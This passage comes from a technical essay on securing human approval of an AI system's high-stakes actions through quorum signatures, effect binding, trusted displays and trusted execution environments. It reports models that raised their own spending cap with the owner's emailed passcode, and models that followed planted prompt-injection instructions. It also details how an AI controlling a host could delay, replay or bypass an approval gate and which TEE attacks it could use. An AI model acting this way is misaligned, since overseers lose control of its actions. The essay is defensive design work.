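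In step 6, the controller saves the number before it drops the lines. If the power fails between the two, the officials have to sign again. If the controller dropped the lines first, a power failure could leave a used order looking unused, and somebody could then send it again after technicians had cleaned and reconnected the machines. For a payment, the same mistake would pay the supplier twice.

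### What the switch has to store

A valid signature stays valid forever, so the signature check alone cannot stop someone resending an old order (a *replay*). The controller needs other information to recognise a replay.

| Stored value | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | Orders signed with somebody else's key | An attacker replaces the key |
| The switch's own name | Using one provider's order at another provider | The switch accepts a name sent over the network |
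| Number of the last order | Using an order twice | Restoring a backup brings back an earlier number |
| Clock | Using an order for the first time long after approval | An attacker turns the clock back |
| Rules version | Using an order approved under rules that have since changed | The switch never hears of the change |

The order number and the clock cover different cases. Suppose the officials sign order 41, but the infection clears up before anyone sends the order. The switch has never received order 41, so the stored number would not block it three months later, when some of the addresses may belong to other customers. An expiry time ten minutes after signing would block it. But with only an expiry time, the service could resend the order within those ten minutes and disconnect a hospital that a technician had just reconnected.

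Accepting only numbers higher than the last one has the minor drawback that the switch refuses order 41 if order 42 arrives first. The controller could instead keep a list of used orders and delete each entry once the order has expired. Either way, the protection depends on memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state. Chepuri and Srivastava note that a random one-time number in each order is not enough if the system forgets which ones it has used. They require stable storage, a counter that can only increase, or a trusted remote record.

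The rules version deals with stale approvals. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several ways an approval goes stale: the evidence expires, a new policy replaces the old one, or the approval covers an earlier form of the action. The officials can cancel every outstanding order at once by raising the version number, provided the switch receives the update. Wang (2026) points out in *ZeroGate* that an approval and a gate can agree when both are out of date. A switch that has lost contact with the officials cannot receive notice that they have withdrawn an order, so short expiry times are the main protection in that case.

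In a country with 40 providers, each switch keeps its own record of used orders. Wang describes how separate databases can each accept a copy of the same approval, because neither has a record of its use at the other. An order that specifies which switch it is for avoids this.

The officials will also need to replace the public key eventually, and the switch should require the old quorum's signature on the new key. If three of the five lose their shares, nobody can produce that signature. Someone then has to visit the switch and install a key by hand, and that procedure bypasses the quorum unless it also requires several people.

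### Checking permission or supplying a missing part

All of this still relies on a program that checks the signature before acting. The switch can drop lines without a signature, so an attacker who changes the program to skip the check removes the gate. The mathematics protects only the approval, so the code that checks it needs other protections, including the choice of where it runs.

A stronger arrangement is to withhold something the actuator needs. If a company encrypts a confidential archive and divides the decryption key among five directors, a program that skips every check still has only unreadable data. A software-signing key works in a similar way if customers' machines reject updates without its signature. A blockchain payment also requires a signature, because the computers that maintain the shared ledger reject a transfer without it.

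This suits few actuators, because most need no secret to work. A valve needs only current for its motor, and a switch drops a line by ceasing to forward traffic. Encrypting the switch's bulk-disconnection routine would achieve little, since anyone who controls the switch could write a new one in minutes. A withheld key may also protect only the first use. Once the directors have decrypted the archive, the program that received it can keep a copy and publish it later.

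*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a draft, proposes withholding "completion material" until a final check succeeds. Examples include readable text and signals that enable a device to write or transmit. Only the text supplies missing information. A "write-enable" signal is a permission, and it protects only if the attacker cannot generate it some other way. The sealed gas valve meets this condition because opening the housing to power the motor directly would jam the valve shut.

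### How much protection three of five gives

The earlier figure for mistaken approvals also applies to stolen keys. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each official, independently of the others, the chance of compromising enough officials to meet the quorum is 0.12%.

Independence is a generous assumption for officials who use the same phone, the same signing app and the same help desk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all five shares together, such as a faulty app update or a leftover copy of the key on the computer that created it. The chance that the quorum falls is then

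0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%, nearly ten times as high. The table shows what other thresholds would do, with each official absent 10% of the time as before.

| Officials required | Quorum compromised, independent cases | Quorum compromised, with 1% shared cause | Quorum available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 99.1% |
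| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 59.0% |

If the officials are independent, requiring four signatures instead of three makes a compromise almost forty times less likely. With the shared cause included, the change lowers the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and the officials fail to form a quorum of four about one time in twelve. Designers would do better to make the shared cause less likely. To bring the total risk below 0.2% with three signatures, they would have to cut the probability of that cause from 1% to about one in 1,200. To reduce it, they could give officials different makes of device and different signing programs, and generate the key without a single dealer.

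Absences can have a shared cause too. A 1% chance that nobody can sign lowers availability from 99.1% to 98.2%. That figure is probably optimistic for the network-defence service, because the infection it is meant to stop may have disrupted the network that carries the officials' signatures. The officials need a separate way to reach the switch.

### What developers have tested

Chepuri and Srivastava designed AuthGuard-R for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission that specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. One gate compares every proposed action with the mission, and a second checks physical safety. Suppose a hospital robot has orders to take medicine to Station 101, and its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. The new route may be safe, but the first gate refuses it because the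 operator signed for Station 101. The most dangerous actions also need a threshold signature over the mission, the action, a summary of the robot's state, an expiry time and a counter.

In 240 trials with two language models, planted instructions led the models to propose 109 actions outside the mission, and AuthGuard-R rejected all of them. With fixed attack texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instruction in 18% of trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 83%. These results are good evidence for putting the check outside the model, but weaker evidence about quorums, because the authors tested an attempt to get round threshold approval in only one hand-built case. They have not yet run the system on a simulator or a physical robot. Their threat model also excludes commands that reach the robot's controller after the gate, so the results do not cover bypasses.

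Another limit is that the gate enforces a validly signed mission even when the operator has left out a necessary condition. In an early run, it let a robot return to base because nobody had written into the mission that the robot should do so only when its battery was low.

ZeroGate, which Wang built and measured, is designed mainly to ensure that each approval is used only once. One issuer signs a short-lived approval for one exact action, so there is no quorum. A local gate rebuilds the action from the outgoing request and compares it with the approval. It then marks the approval as used and saves a receipt in a single database transaction. When eight processes presented the same approval at once, the gate admitted only one. In 4,800 real writes to cloud storage, every stored file matched what the issuer had approved. Once the gate had the approval, the final check took about 11 milliseconds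 or less in 95% of cases, which is negligible compared with the time needed to reach three officials.

Testing also showed that ZeroGate read the time before it waited its turn for the database, so an approval could expire during the wait and still pass. Wang moved the clock reading to after the wait and repeated the measurements. The switch's controller could easily contain the same error.

A more serious limitation is that the storage service accepts a receipt from the caller without confirming that the gate issued it. Anyone with the service's access credential, including an AI system, could make up a receipt and skip the gate. Wang acknowledges this and treats the program that holds the credential as trusted.

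Das proposes the most complete check at the actuator, in a personal draft with no standing as an internet standard. A protected component first approves the exact action. The last component before the effect then independently verifies the action's digest, destination and expiry time, its own identity, and the current policy and revocation versions. It uses up the approval before acting. If it cannot verify something, it blocks the action.

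The draft describes this as hardware-enforced, but Das has tested it only in software. A Python program passed all 58 tests, including one in which only one of 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same approval succeeded. A complete check took a median of 0.39 milliseconds. The program had no hardware isolation and no quorum of hardware security modules, and its "actuator" was a function call. Das acknowledges that a software library cannot prove there is no other way to produce the same effect.

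The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends storing keys in protected hardware or dividing them among several parties, and requiring quorum approval for high-value actions. It rates the remaining risk as very low unless several layers fail together, but no test results support the recommendation. One of the survey's sample configurations requires two of three signers: a hardware wallet, a key share and a "human backup". If the agent's software can use the first two, the agent can move money without any person's consent.

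None of these tests used a working quorum to control a physical device. A useful trial of the switch would use real key shares on five people's devices and include the failures that the software tests left out. Testers would restore the controller from a backup and send it an old order, turn back its clock, and cut its power after it saves an order number but before it drops the lines.

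## Tying each approval to the exact action

Three valid signatures prove that three officials' devices signed the same digest, but not that the officials wanted the action behind it. Officials can't tell from a digest what the order is, so they judge the order by a description on a screen, while the device signs whatever data it has received. If the description and the data differ, the valid signatures can authorise an action the officials didn't approve.

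### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers used this gap to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

*A $1.5 billion hack* (Oman Observer, 2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a theft from a wallet that required three signatures to release money. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, the chief financial officer called to say that the money was gone.

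The executives reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, the wallet's supplier. The hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer, which let them tamper with that page. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays Zhou's account that all the signers saw the correct address and details on Safe's genuine site. But their signing devices received different data. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the signed request gave the attackers control of the wallet, which they then emptied.

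The quorum worked, in that three people signed and the wallet's program checked their signatures against the exact data it then executed. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in that program, and the forensic firms that Bybit hired found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's infrastructure. Requiring five signatures instead of three would have helped little if all five signers had relied on the same web page.

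The signers could also have noticed the switch on their signing devices. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who said that they approved without verifying the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues also say that the signers did not check carefully, but note that the two requests looked only slightly different, that the underlying data was not human-readable, and that Bybit had intentionally signed a similar request before. Telling people to check more carefully does little good when they have to check a long string of code.

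Rivas and colleagues conclude that a simpler wallet, limited to the transfers Bybit needed, could have shown its requests in readable form, and that an automatic check against a fixed policy might have stopped the theft. Both suggestions apply to the network-defence switch. Orders are much easier to display accurately when the controller accepts only a few kinds than when it runs any script it receives.

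### One description for the screen, the signature and the switch

*Effect binding* means tying an approval to one exact action, so that nobody can use it for another. It requires the officials' screens, their signatures and the switch to work from the same description:

1. A component that the AI system cannot reach, rather than the AI system itself, writes the order in a fixed format. This text is the canonical description.
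2. Trusted code produces the text on the officials' screens from this description, not from the AI system's account of it.
3. The officials sign its digest as before, and the switch carries out the copy that the gate has stored. If the AI system later submits a different version, the gate refuses it.

Suppose a request lists 4,200 machines to disconnect and has a second field listing 4,000 exceptions. If the display program reads the second field but the switch ignores it, the officials approve 200 disconnections and the switch disconnects all 4,200 machines. A canonical format prevents this by disallowing any field it doesn't define.

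An approver with ten minutes to decide can't use a list of 4,200 addresses, even if it is accurate. The summary "4,200 infected machines" is readable, but it could also describe a list full of hospitals. A better display might show 3,900 home connections, 290 office machines and 10 machines at two named hospitals, with the full list underneath. To produce this breakdown, the display program needs a register of who uses each address, and the service must not be able to edit that register. The claim that the machines are infected still comes from the service, so the display should label it as the service's claim.

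Other details can come from a more reliable source than the AI system. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes that the software running an agent should use the live network connection to record which service a request is going to, so the model requesting an action cannot misstate its destination. A person would approve one exact action by signing its hash. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

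Payment regulators have already adopted a version of effect binding. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes the European rules of 2018, which link the code that authorises a remote payment to its amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. If a customer approves €40 for a bookshop, a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it to send €4,000 somewhere else.

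Amount and payee cover most of what matters in a payment, but other actions have more details that can do harm. An email's effect depends on its text, its attachments and every recipient. When Kodathala and colleagues tested a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the payee and amount, and 6% when it saw everything.

### What a trusted display changed in tests

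Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect an action. An attacker who has compromised the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that then executes. Typing "yes" in a chat with the agent fails the first condition, because the agent may control the chat. A one-time code fails the second, because it isn't tied to a specific action. If the agent wrote the text of a phone notification, the person is approving the agent's description of the action, which can mislead.

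A design called ASU puts a gateway on a separate machine. The agent sends a request and receives only a reference number. The gateway writes the canonical description and sends a page based on it to the user's phone, which signs the digest with a key it holds. The page lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted. The gateway then executes its stored copy.

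ASU's binding blocked every attempt at four kinds of attack that change or reuse an approved action. The same attacks succeeded every time when approvals covered only a session.

Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of an ordinary task and an attack. Deceptive descriptions of the agent's actions succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's text, and 3% of the time when the approver saw the trusted display. The 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without approval.

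The approver was a program that compared the display with the user's task without error. No people took part in the tests, so the 3% shows what a good display makes possible but doesn't measure how often tired officials would catch a deception. A second program, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever it could see one, let 54% of attacks through even with the trusted display. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. It would be prudent to show officials the service's reasons only after they have read the order.

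Some organisations already let language models approve agents' actions, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. They caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted display. All 15 models approved one request based on the description but refused it based on the trusted display. Unlike the believing program, they relied little on the agent's explanation, and removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

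The models also refused 16% of the harmless near misses when they saw the trusted display, and none when they saw the descriptions. Of these 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that the test materials had in place of a real message, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. But real orders also contain odd-looking details that don't matter, and a fuller display gives approvers more of them to object to.

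Kodathala and colleagues used an automatic proof tool to show that ASU executes only what the user approved, provided three assumptions hold. The user must decide from the trusted part of the display, nobody else may register the user's first key, and the page that requests a signature must show the same action that the device signs. Dropping any one of them made an attack possible again. The third assumption is the one that failed at Bybit.

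Moving the approval to a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine. This is unsurprising because none of the experiments tampered with that machine's screen. Bybit's attackers, however, controlled what the signers saw on their computers, and the natural defence against that is a separate device with a readable display.

Many existing tools don't even bind an approval to a specific action. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building agents. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, and four of those allowed the action to change after approval. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents and Google's payment protocol, which they tested separately, did bind approvals to actions.

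### An approval the AI system cannot take over

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) calls human approval *inalienable* if an AI system cannot give it in the person's place, even when the system controls the person's computer. A service that accepts such an approval for an action can be certain that the person received a request for that action and approved it.

They first showed how easily an ordinary approval fails. They gave ten models a cryptocurrency wallet with a daily spending cap and asked them to pay three invoices that together exceeded it. Raising the cap required a passcode that the wallet company emailed to the owner, but the models could read the owner's email. Nine of the ten models used the passcode to raise their own cap at least once in 20 runs each, with no attacker involved. The company has since warned users not to give an agent access to that inbox.

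Breckenridge and colleagues then proved that no protocol can provide inalienable approval if everything between the person and the service passes through a computer that the AI system controls. The AI system sees everything the person receives, so it can work out what an approval would look like and send one itself. A password doesn't help if the person set it up through the same computer.

Adding a trusted device solves the problem only if its two links are good enough. On the link between the person and the device, one of these must be true:

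- the device can show the person something that the AI system cannot read, such as a one-time code next to the order;
- the person can send the device something that the AI system cannot forge, such as the press of a physical button after reading a trusted display.

The link between the device and the service can meet either of the same two conditions. The service can send the device a secret that the AI system cannot read, or the device can send the service messages that the AI system cannot forge. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that meeting one condition on each link is necessary and sufficient.

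The device needs a display as well as a button because a press shows only that the person said yes, not what they agreed to. If an attacker can choose the text the person reads, a genuine press approves whatever the device is about to sign. By this standard, a common security key with a button and no screen is inadequate, as are codes from an authenticator app or a text message.

The link to the service can fail when somebody registers the device. If the switch accepts any key labelled as an official's, the AI system can register its own key. Some devices can provide a signature, traceable to the manufacturer, proving that they generated the key themselves.

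An official might also want the AI system to take over. For example, someone woken for the fifth time in a week may be tempted to copy the key onto the service. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol *strong* if it prevents this too, which requires a key that even its owner cannot extract. The official can still press the button without reading, but cannot plausibly blame the AI system for the approval.

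The prototype, Countersign, is an app for ordinary phones that displays the action and asks for a fingerprint or face scan. It relies on the phone's operating system to show the right text. Android phones can provide some evidence that the operating system is intact, but iPhones offer no equivalent. The proof covers only one person with one device and assumes the service carries out exactly what the person approved.

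### Problems peculiar to groups

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft requires every approver's signature to contain the same action digest. If a go-between persuades one official to sign for 200 machines and two others to sign for 4,200, there is no quorum for either order. But officials can still sign the same order for different reasons, as when the service tells one that the hospital has agreed to be disconnected and another that the machines there are spares. Schrock recommends that the verifier flag any differences in the context each person signed. The gate could also include the supporting evidence in the order, so that the digest covers it. Officials should also be able to talk to each other on a channel that the service cannot write to.

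For high-value decisions that people approve in a set order, Schrock recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions. This makes later approvals better informed but less independent. Suppose that three officials vote in turn on a bad order, and each would mistakenly approve it 5% of the time. If they judge independently, all three approve about one bad order in 8,000. If the second and third each copy the first signature half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the chance is

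0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.014,

or about one in 73. When the order of signing doesn't matter, as with the network-defence service, it is better to hide approvals until everyone has voted. Refusals are different, because an official who has spotted a hospital on the list should be able to warn the others immediately. Schrock's draft lets approvers sign a refusal, which stays on the record.

Where the order of approvals matters, the latest version of the draft has each approver sign a digest of the previous person's completed approval. Earlier versions let people sign in reverse and present the result as if it were in the right order. The new chain shows that a later signature depended on an earlier one, but Schrock notes that it doesn't prove anyone read or understood what they signed. The same is true of a threshold signature, which shows only that enough key shares were used.

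Fatigue affects all the officials at once. If constant requests raise each official's error rate from 5% to 20%, a quorum of three out of five approves about one bad order in 17 instead of one in 860. An attacker who can submit 20 bad orders then has about a 70% chance of getting at least one through.

Kodathala and colleagues tested flooding a single simulated approver with requests. The attack always succeeded with request limits turned off, and succeeded 45 to 60% of the time with them on. None of the seven agent packages where they could measure pending approval requests limited their number.

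ASU allows one pending request per session and blocks a requester after three refusals. On the network-defence switch, a complete block could stop the officials from acting during a real infection, just as a limit on failed attempts could. After the third refusal, the gate could instead accept new orders only when an official asks for them.

Asking the approver less often helps only if the remaining requests cover the right actions. In another simulation, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the approver had to decide on every action, and in 62% when the approver was never asked. When the approver was asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but most of those successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. Kodathala and colleagues stress that the ranking of these policies changes with the fatigue rates they assumed.

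Schrock suggests recording when each approver received, opened and approved a request. If someone approves a list of 4,200 machines two seconds after opening it, that is good evidence that they didn't read it, and the switch could reject the approval. But the times come from the software that collects the signatures, so they are not very trustworthy if the AI system can influence that software. An organisation could also occasionally send its officials a test order that they should refuse, with the switch set to ignore it, and measure how many approve.

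### Actions split into harmless parts

Effect binding protects each action separately, so it doesn't help against harm that an AI system spreads over many small actions. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting a payment into pieces too small to need approval always succeeded when there was no limit on the total and never succeeded when there was one.

By default, ASU requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, counting everything a user's agents do except reading. The money limit alone would still let an agent that stays just below it spend almost $28,800 a day, so a designer also needs limits over longer periods. For the switch, limiting how many machines are disconnected at once is better than limiting how many it cuts off each day. A daily limit of 900 allows 27,000 disconnections in a month, but with a limit on the current total, no more than 900 machines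 are ever disconnected at once, provided that the count includes every provider.

The running total has to be kept where the AI system cannot reset it. Google's payment protocol supports spending budgets, but in the tests, two payments that were each under the budget both went through unless the company using the protocol kept its own total of past spending.

Standing permissions create a similar problem. ASU lets a user approve similar actions in advance, within fixed limits on amount, number and time, and never for a new recipient. In a test of attempts to stretch such permissions, allowing them reduced successful attacks from 20% to zero for the simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details, but raised them from 30% to 70% for a careless approver, because one careless approval also covered the later actions. ASU therefore requires new approval once the total passes its limit, whatever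 the user has already permitted.

Limits on totals catch only harm that builds up through actions of the same kind. The service might lower the priority of a hospital's traffic, switch off its backup line for maintenance, and a week later disconnect one faulty router. These are small steps of different kinds, so a count of disconnections would miss their combined effect. The gate could instead limit results, for example by requiring a quorum for any change that would leave a hospital with fewer than two working connections. This requires an accurate model of the network, and someone must decide beforehand which results matter.

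An AI system can also do harm by carrying out only part of what the officials approved. Breckenridge and colleagues note that an adversary who blocks or reorders approved messages can turn individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence. They leave this problem to the service that receives the messages. Suppose the officials approve one order to move a hospital's bookings to a backup system and another to disconnect the infected booking server. If only the second order arrives, the hospital loses its bookings even though every signature is valid. The officials can prevent this by signing a single order for both steps that requires the switch to confirm that the backup is running before disconnecting the server.

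## Trusted execution environments as the place where the gate runs

The switch uses a program to check signatures, order numbers and expiry times, and whoever controls the computer's operating system can normally rewrite that program. AI agents can gain this control, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. As a defence, processor makers offer *trusted execution environments* (TEEs), which are parts of the processor that run code the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or secretly change.

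### What the processor protects

A TEE allows one party to run the chip, another to secure it, and a third to control the data inside, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. In the network-defence example, an internet provider could own the server, AMD could secure the chip, and the five officials could decide which gate program runs there. The provider's administrators would then be unable to alter the vote count.

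AMD's version is called SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it as a design that treats the hypervisor as an adversary. A hypervisor is the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, and it normally has full access to all of them. The processor encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. The officials still have to trust AMD, whoever has physical possession of the server, and the gate's own code. Running the gate in a TEE does not make faults in that code any harder to exploit.

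| Kind | What it shields | Consequence for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program, called an *enclave* | The shielded part can be very small, but developers have to write it specially |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Existing software needs few changes, but its operating system joins the trusted computing base |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | As for TDX |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Work on a graphics processor | Useful for running AI models, but checking signatures needs no graphics processor |

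Anderson's rule that a reference monitor should be small enough to test completely favours SGX. But *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server chips and support existing systems only into the early 2030s. For long-lived equipment, designers will probably have to use a protected virtual machine and strip its operating system down to what the gate needs.

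### Releasing a key only to the approved gate

Suppose the line equipment, which drops customers' connections, is too simple to count officials' signatures and can check only one. The provider can set it to obey only commands signed with a particular *command key*, and ensure that only the gate ever holds that key. This requires *attestation*, a statement, signed by the hardware, of which code it is running. With AMD's scheme, this could work as follows.

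1. Engineers build the gate as a fixed file, and reviewers compute its digest. The officials add the digest to a list of approved versions on a key server, a separate machine that holds the command key.
2. When the provider's server starts the gate, a security processor inside the chip computes the digest of what it has actually loaded. This digest is the *measurement*.
3. The gate creates a new pair of keys in its protected memory. It requests a report that includes a digest of its new public key and a random number that the key server has just sent.
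4. The security processor signs the report. Its signing key derives from a secret fixed in the chip during manufacture.
5. The key server traces the signature back to AMD through a chain of certificates. It then compares the measurement with the approved list and checks the firmware version and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
6. The key server encrypts the command key so that only the gate's new private key can open it. The provider's computer delivers the message without being able to read it.

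If an attacker changes one instruction in the gate before it starts, the measurement changes and the key server does not release the key. The altered gate may run, but the line equipment ignores it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Intel's TDX produces reports in a similar way, except that one small Intel program signs the report and another certifies the first program's key.

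Like new releases of the switch's software, changes to the list of approved versions need the same quorum as a large cut. Otherwise an AI system that steals one administrator's account could approve its own version of the gate. Removing a faulty version from the list doesn't take back a key that version already has, so the officials also have to replace the command key in the line equipment.

A measurement shows which code started, but not whether that code can be trusted. Asad and colleagues call this "identity, not behavior". The hardware will correctly report the digest of a program even if the program has a back door. Reviewers can connect a digest to the source code they have read only if they can rebuild exactly the measured file from that source. This is not always possible. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone who works at the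 blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the startup firmware for its protected virtual machines, but not the source code.

In 2025, Google's researchers found a flaw in Intel TDX that let the host open a protected virtual machine after it had passed attestation, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities*. A gate running in that virtual machine would already have held the command key. Intel has since patched the flaw.

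### What the host can still do

The gate can communicate with the outside world only through the untrusted host. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP leaves several functions to the hypervisor, including scheduling the protected machine, handling its input and output, and terminating it at any time. They make no claim of availability, because nobody can enforce it against whoever can turn off the host. An AI system that controls the host therefore can't forge three approvals, but it can delay them until the infection has spread.

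Pausing the gate is less obvious but can be worse. Suppose the gate checks an order at 10:00, finds that it expires at 10:10, and is about to send the command when the host freezes it. If the host resumes the gate at 13:00, the gate sends a command that expired almost three hours earlier. The command should therefore include the expiry time, and the line equipment should check it against its own clock. Equipment that is too simple to make this check remains exposed to delayed commands.

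Restoring old data causes a similar problem. SEV-SNP detects when the hypervisor puts old data back into a running machine's memory, but it does not protect the gate's disk. Encrypting the disk hides its contents but does not show how old they are. The host could shut down the gate, restore last week's disk and start it again, and order 41 would look unused. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that researchers in Berlin recently exploited this kind of weakness in ordinary computers. After enough wrong guesses, the computer imposes a ten-minute wait before each new one, so trying all million six-digit PINs takes about 19 years. Someone with the machine could finish in 20 days by resetting the stored count of failures. A gate should keep its last order number somewhere the host cannot reset, such as in the line equipment or on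 the key server, which can send the current number with the key at every restart.

The host can also redirect a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine TEE but sent its data to another, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Officials' approvals are fairly safe from such a diversion because each signed order names its switch, but anyone who receives the command key can use it. If 40 providers run the same gate, all 40 produce the same measurement, so the key server also has to check which machine it is dealing with.

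A gate running in a TEE controls an actuator only if the actuator rejects commands from any other source. If it still accepts an old maintenance password or unsigned commands, an AI system can bypass the gate even when every attestation report is valid. Tom's Hardware notes that protection inside a virtual machine does not necessarily extend to the data the machine exchanges with attached devices. Intel plans to protect that data with a feature called TDX Connect, but has not said when.

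### What it takes to break a TEE

Researchers have broken all the main kinds of trusted execution environment, sometimes with very cheap equipment. KU Leuven announced the Battering RAM attack in September 2025, and Chuang, Seto and colleagues followed a month later with *TEE.fail*. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published both in 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) presented a third physical attack in *DDRop*. Shen and Qin (2026) describe a software-only attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, and The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two more.

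| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the server | Under €50 | Reading and writing of memory that Intel SGX protects; the attack also broke AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a program under AMD SEV-SNP |
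| DDRop | One brief visit, then control of the host's software | $159 | Protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX; less on AMD |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Full control of the host's software and firmware | None | The root attestation secret of a first-generation SEV-SNP chip |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware | None | Reading and writing of SEV-SNP memory, and forged attestation |
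| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | None | Data from machines that SEV-SNP protects |

Stolen attestation keys are especially dangerous for the design with a key server. Whoever holds one can sign a false report identifying an ordinary program as the approved gate, and the key server will then send that program the command key. The real gate keeps running and counting votes correctly, but commands no longer need its approval. The Ritual essay notes that the TEE.fail researchers got a report with nonsensical measurements accepted at Intel's highest trust level. Schneier puts the work at the attacked server at three minutes, and the essay puts it at about fifteen.

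Chuang and colleagues also attacked a blockchain system, Secret, that keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators. They could obtain the master key for the whole network by extracting a single node's private key. If all 40 providers used the same command key, one compromised server would expose every provider's customers, so each provider needs its own key.

The manufacturers do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations. Intel keeps its earlier position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and it told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in existing chips. In response to the earlier attacks, Intel advised anyone who relies on a TEE to understand how well its owner protects it physically, and recommended a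 stronger memory-integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled in this mode. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Asad and colleagues reply that the attacks confirm the manufacturers' decision to leave physical access out of the threat model. That decision is reasonable for a government that keeps the gate in its own guarded building, but much less reassuring when the gate runs in a provider's machine room and must withstand that provider's own staff.

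### Which attacks an AI system could use

An AI system that took over the provider's servers could carry out all three software attacks in the table itself, because they start from control of the host. It makes sense to run the gate on a server that hosts nothing else, with separate administrators and no route from the network-defence service except the one for submitting orders. This makes the host hard to reach, and the TEE is then a second barrier.

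Patches help with many of these flaws. Microsoft and Intel jointly reviewed TDX, examining 29 possible lines of attack and confirming six vulnerabilities, three of which broke its core security guarantee. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) reported in August that flaws in TDX firmware could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks, and that Google had already updated its servers. But new flaws keep appearing. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, gave a software attacker much the same powers over SEV-SNP as *Mior* (2026) later did through another weakness in the same part of the chip.

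AI also makes such flaws easier to find. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that Google's reviewers used off-the-shelf AI tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, during their five-month review of TDX in 2025. Models have improved a lot since then. Defenders can use them too, but an AI system trying to get past the gate needs only one unpatched flaw.

The problem Shen and Qin found is harder to fix. AMD designed its newer signing keys so that a flaw in old firmware could not compromise the keys for later versions. But anyone who has the root secret can derive the key for any version and forge a report that claims the latest one. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. The attack does start from that vulnerability, but a key server still cannot tell the forged report from a genuine one. The safest policy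 is to refuse all first-generation chips, whatever firmware they report.

Physical attacks require a person's help, but perhaps only a little. The agents in AISI's tests approached strangers online, and an AI system with a budget could pay someone. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get access. With DDRop, the person has to help only once, and the attacker does the rest through software.

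An attacker may not need to go near the machine that runs the gate. If the key server accepts a report from any genuine chip, an attestation key stolen from a server in someone's garage works as well as one from the provider's machine room, so the attacker can target the least protected machine that has such a chip.

### Proving whose machine it is

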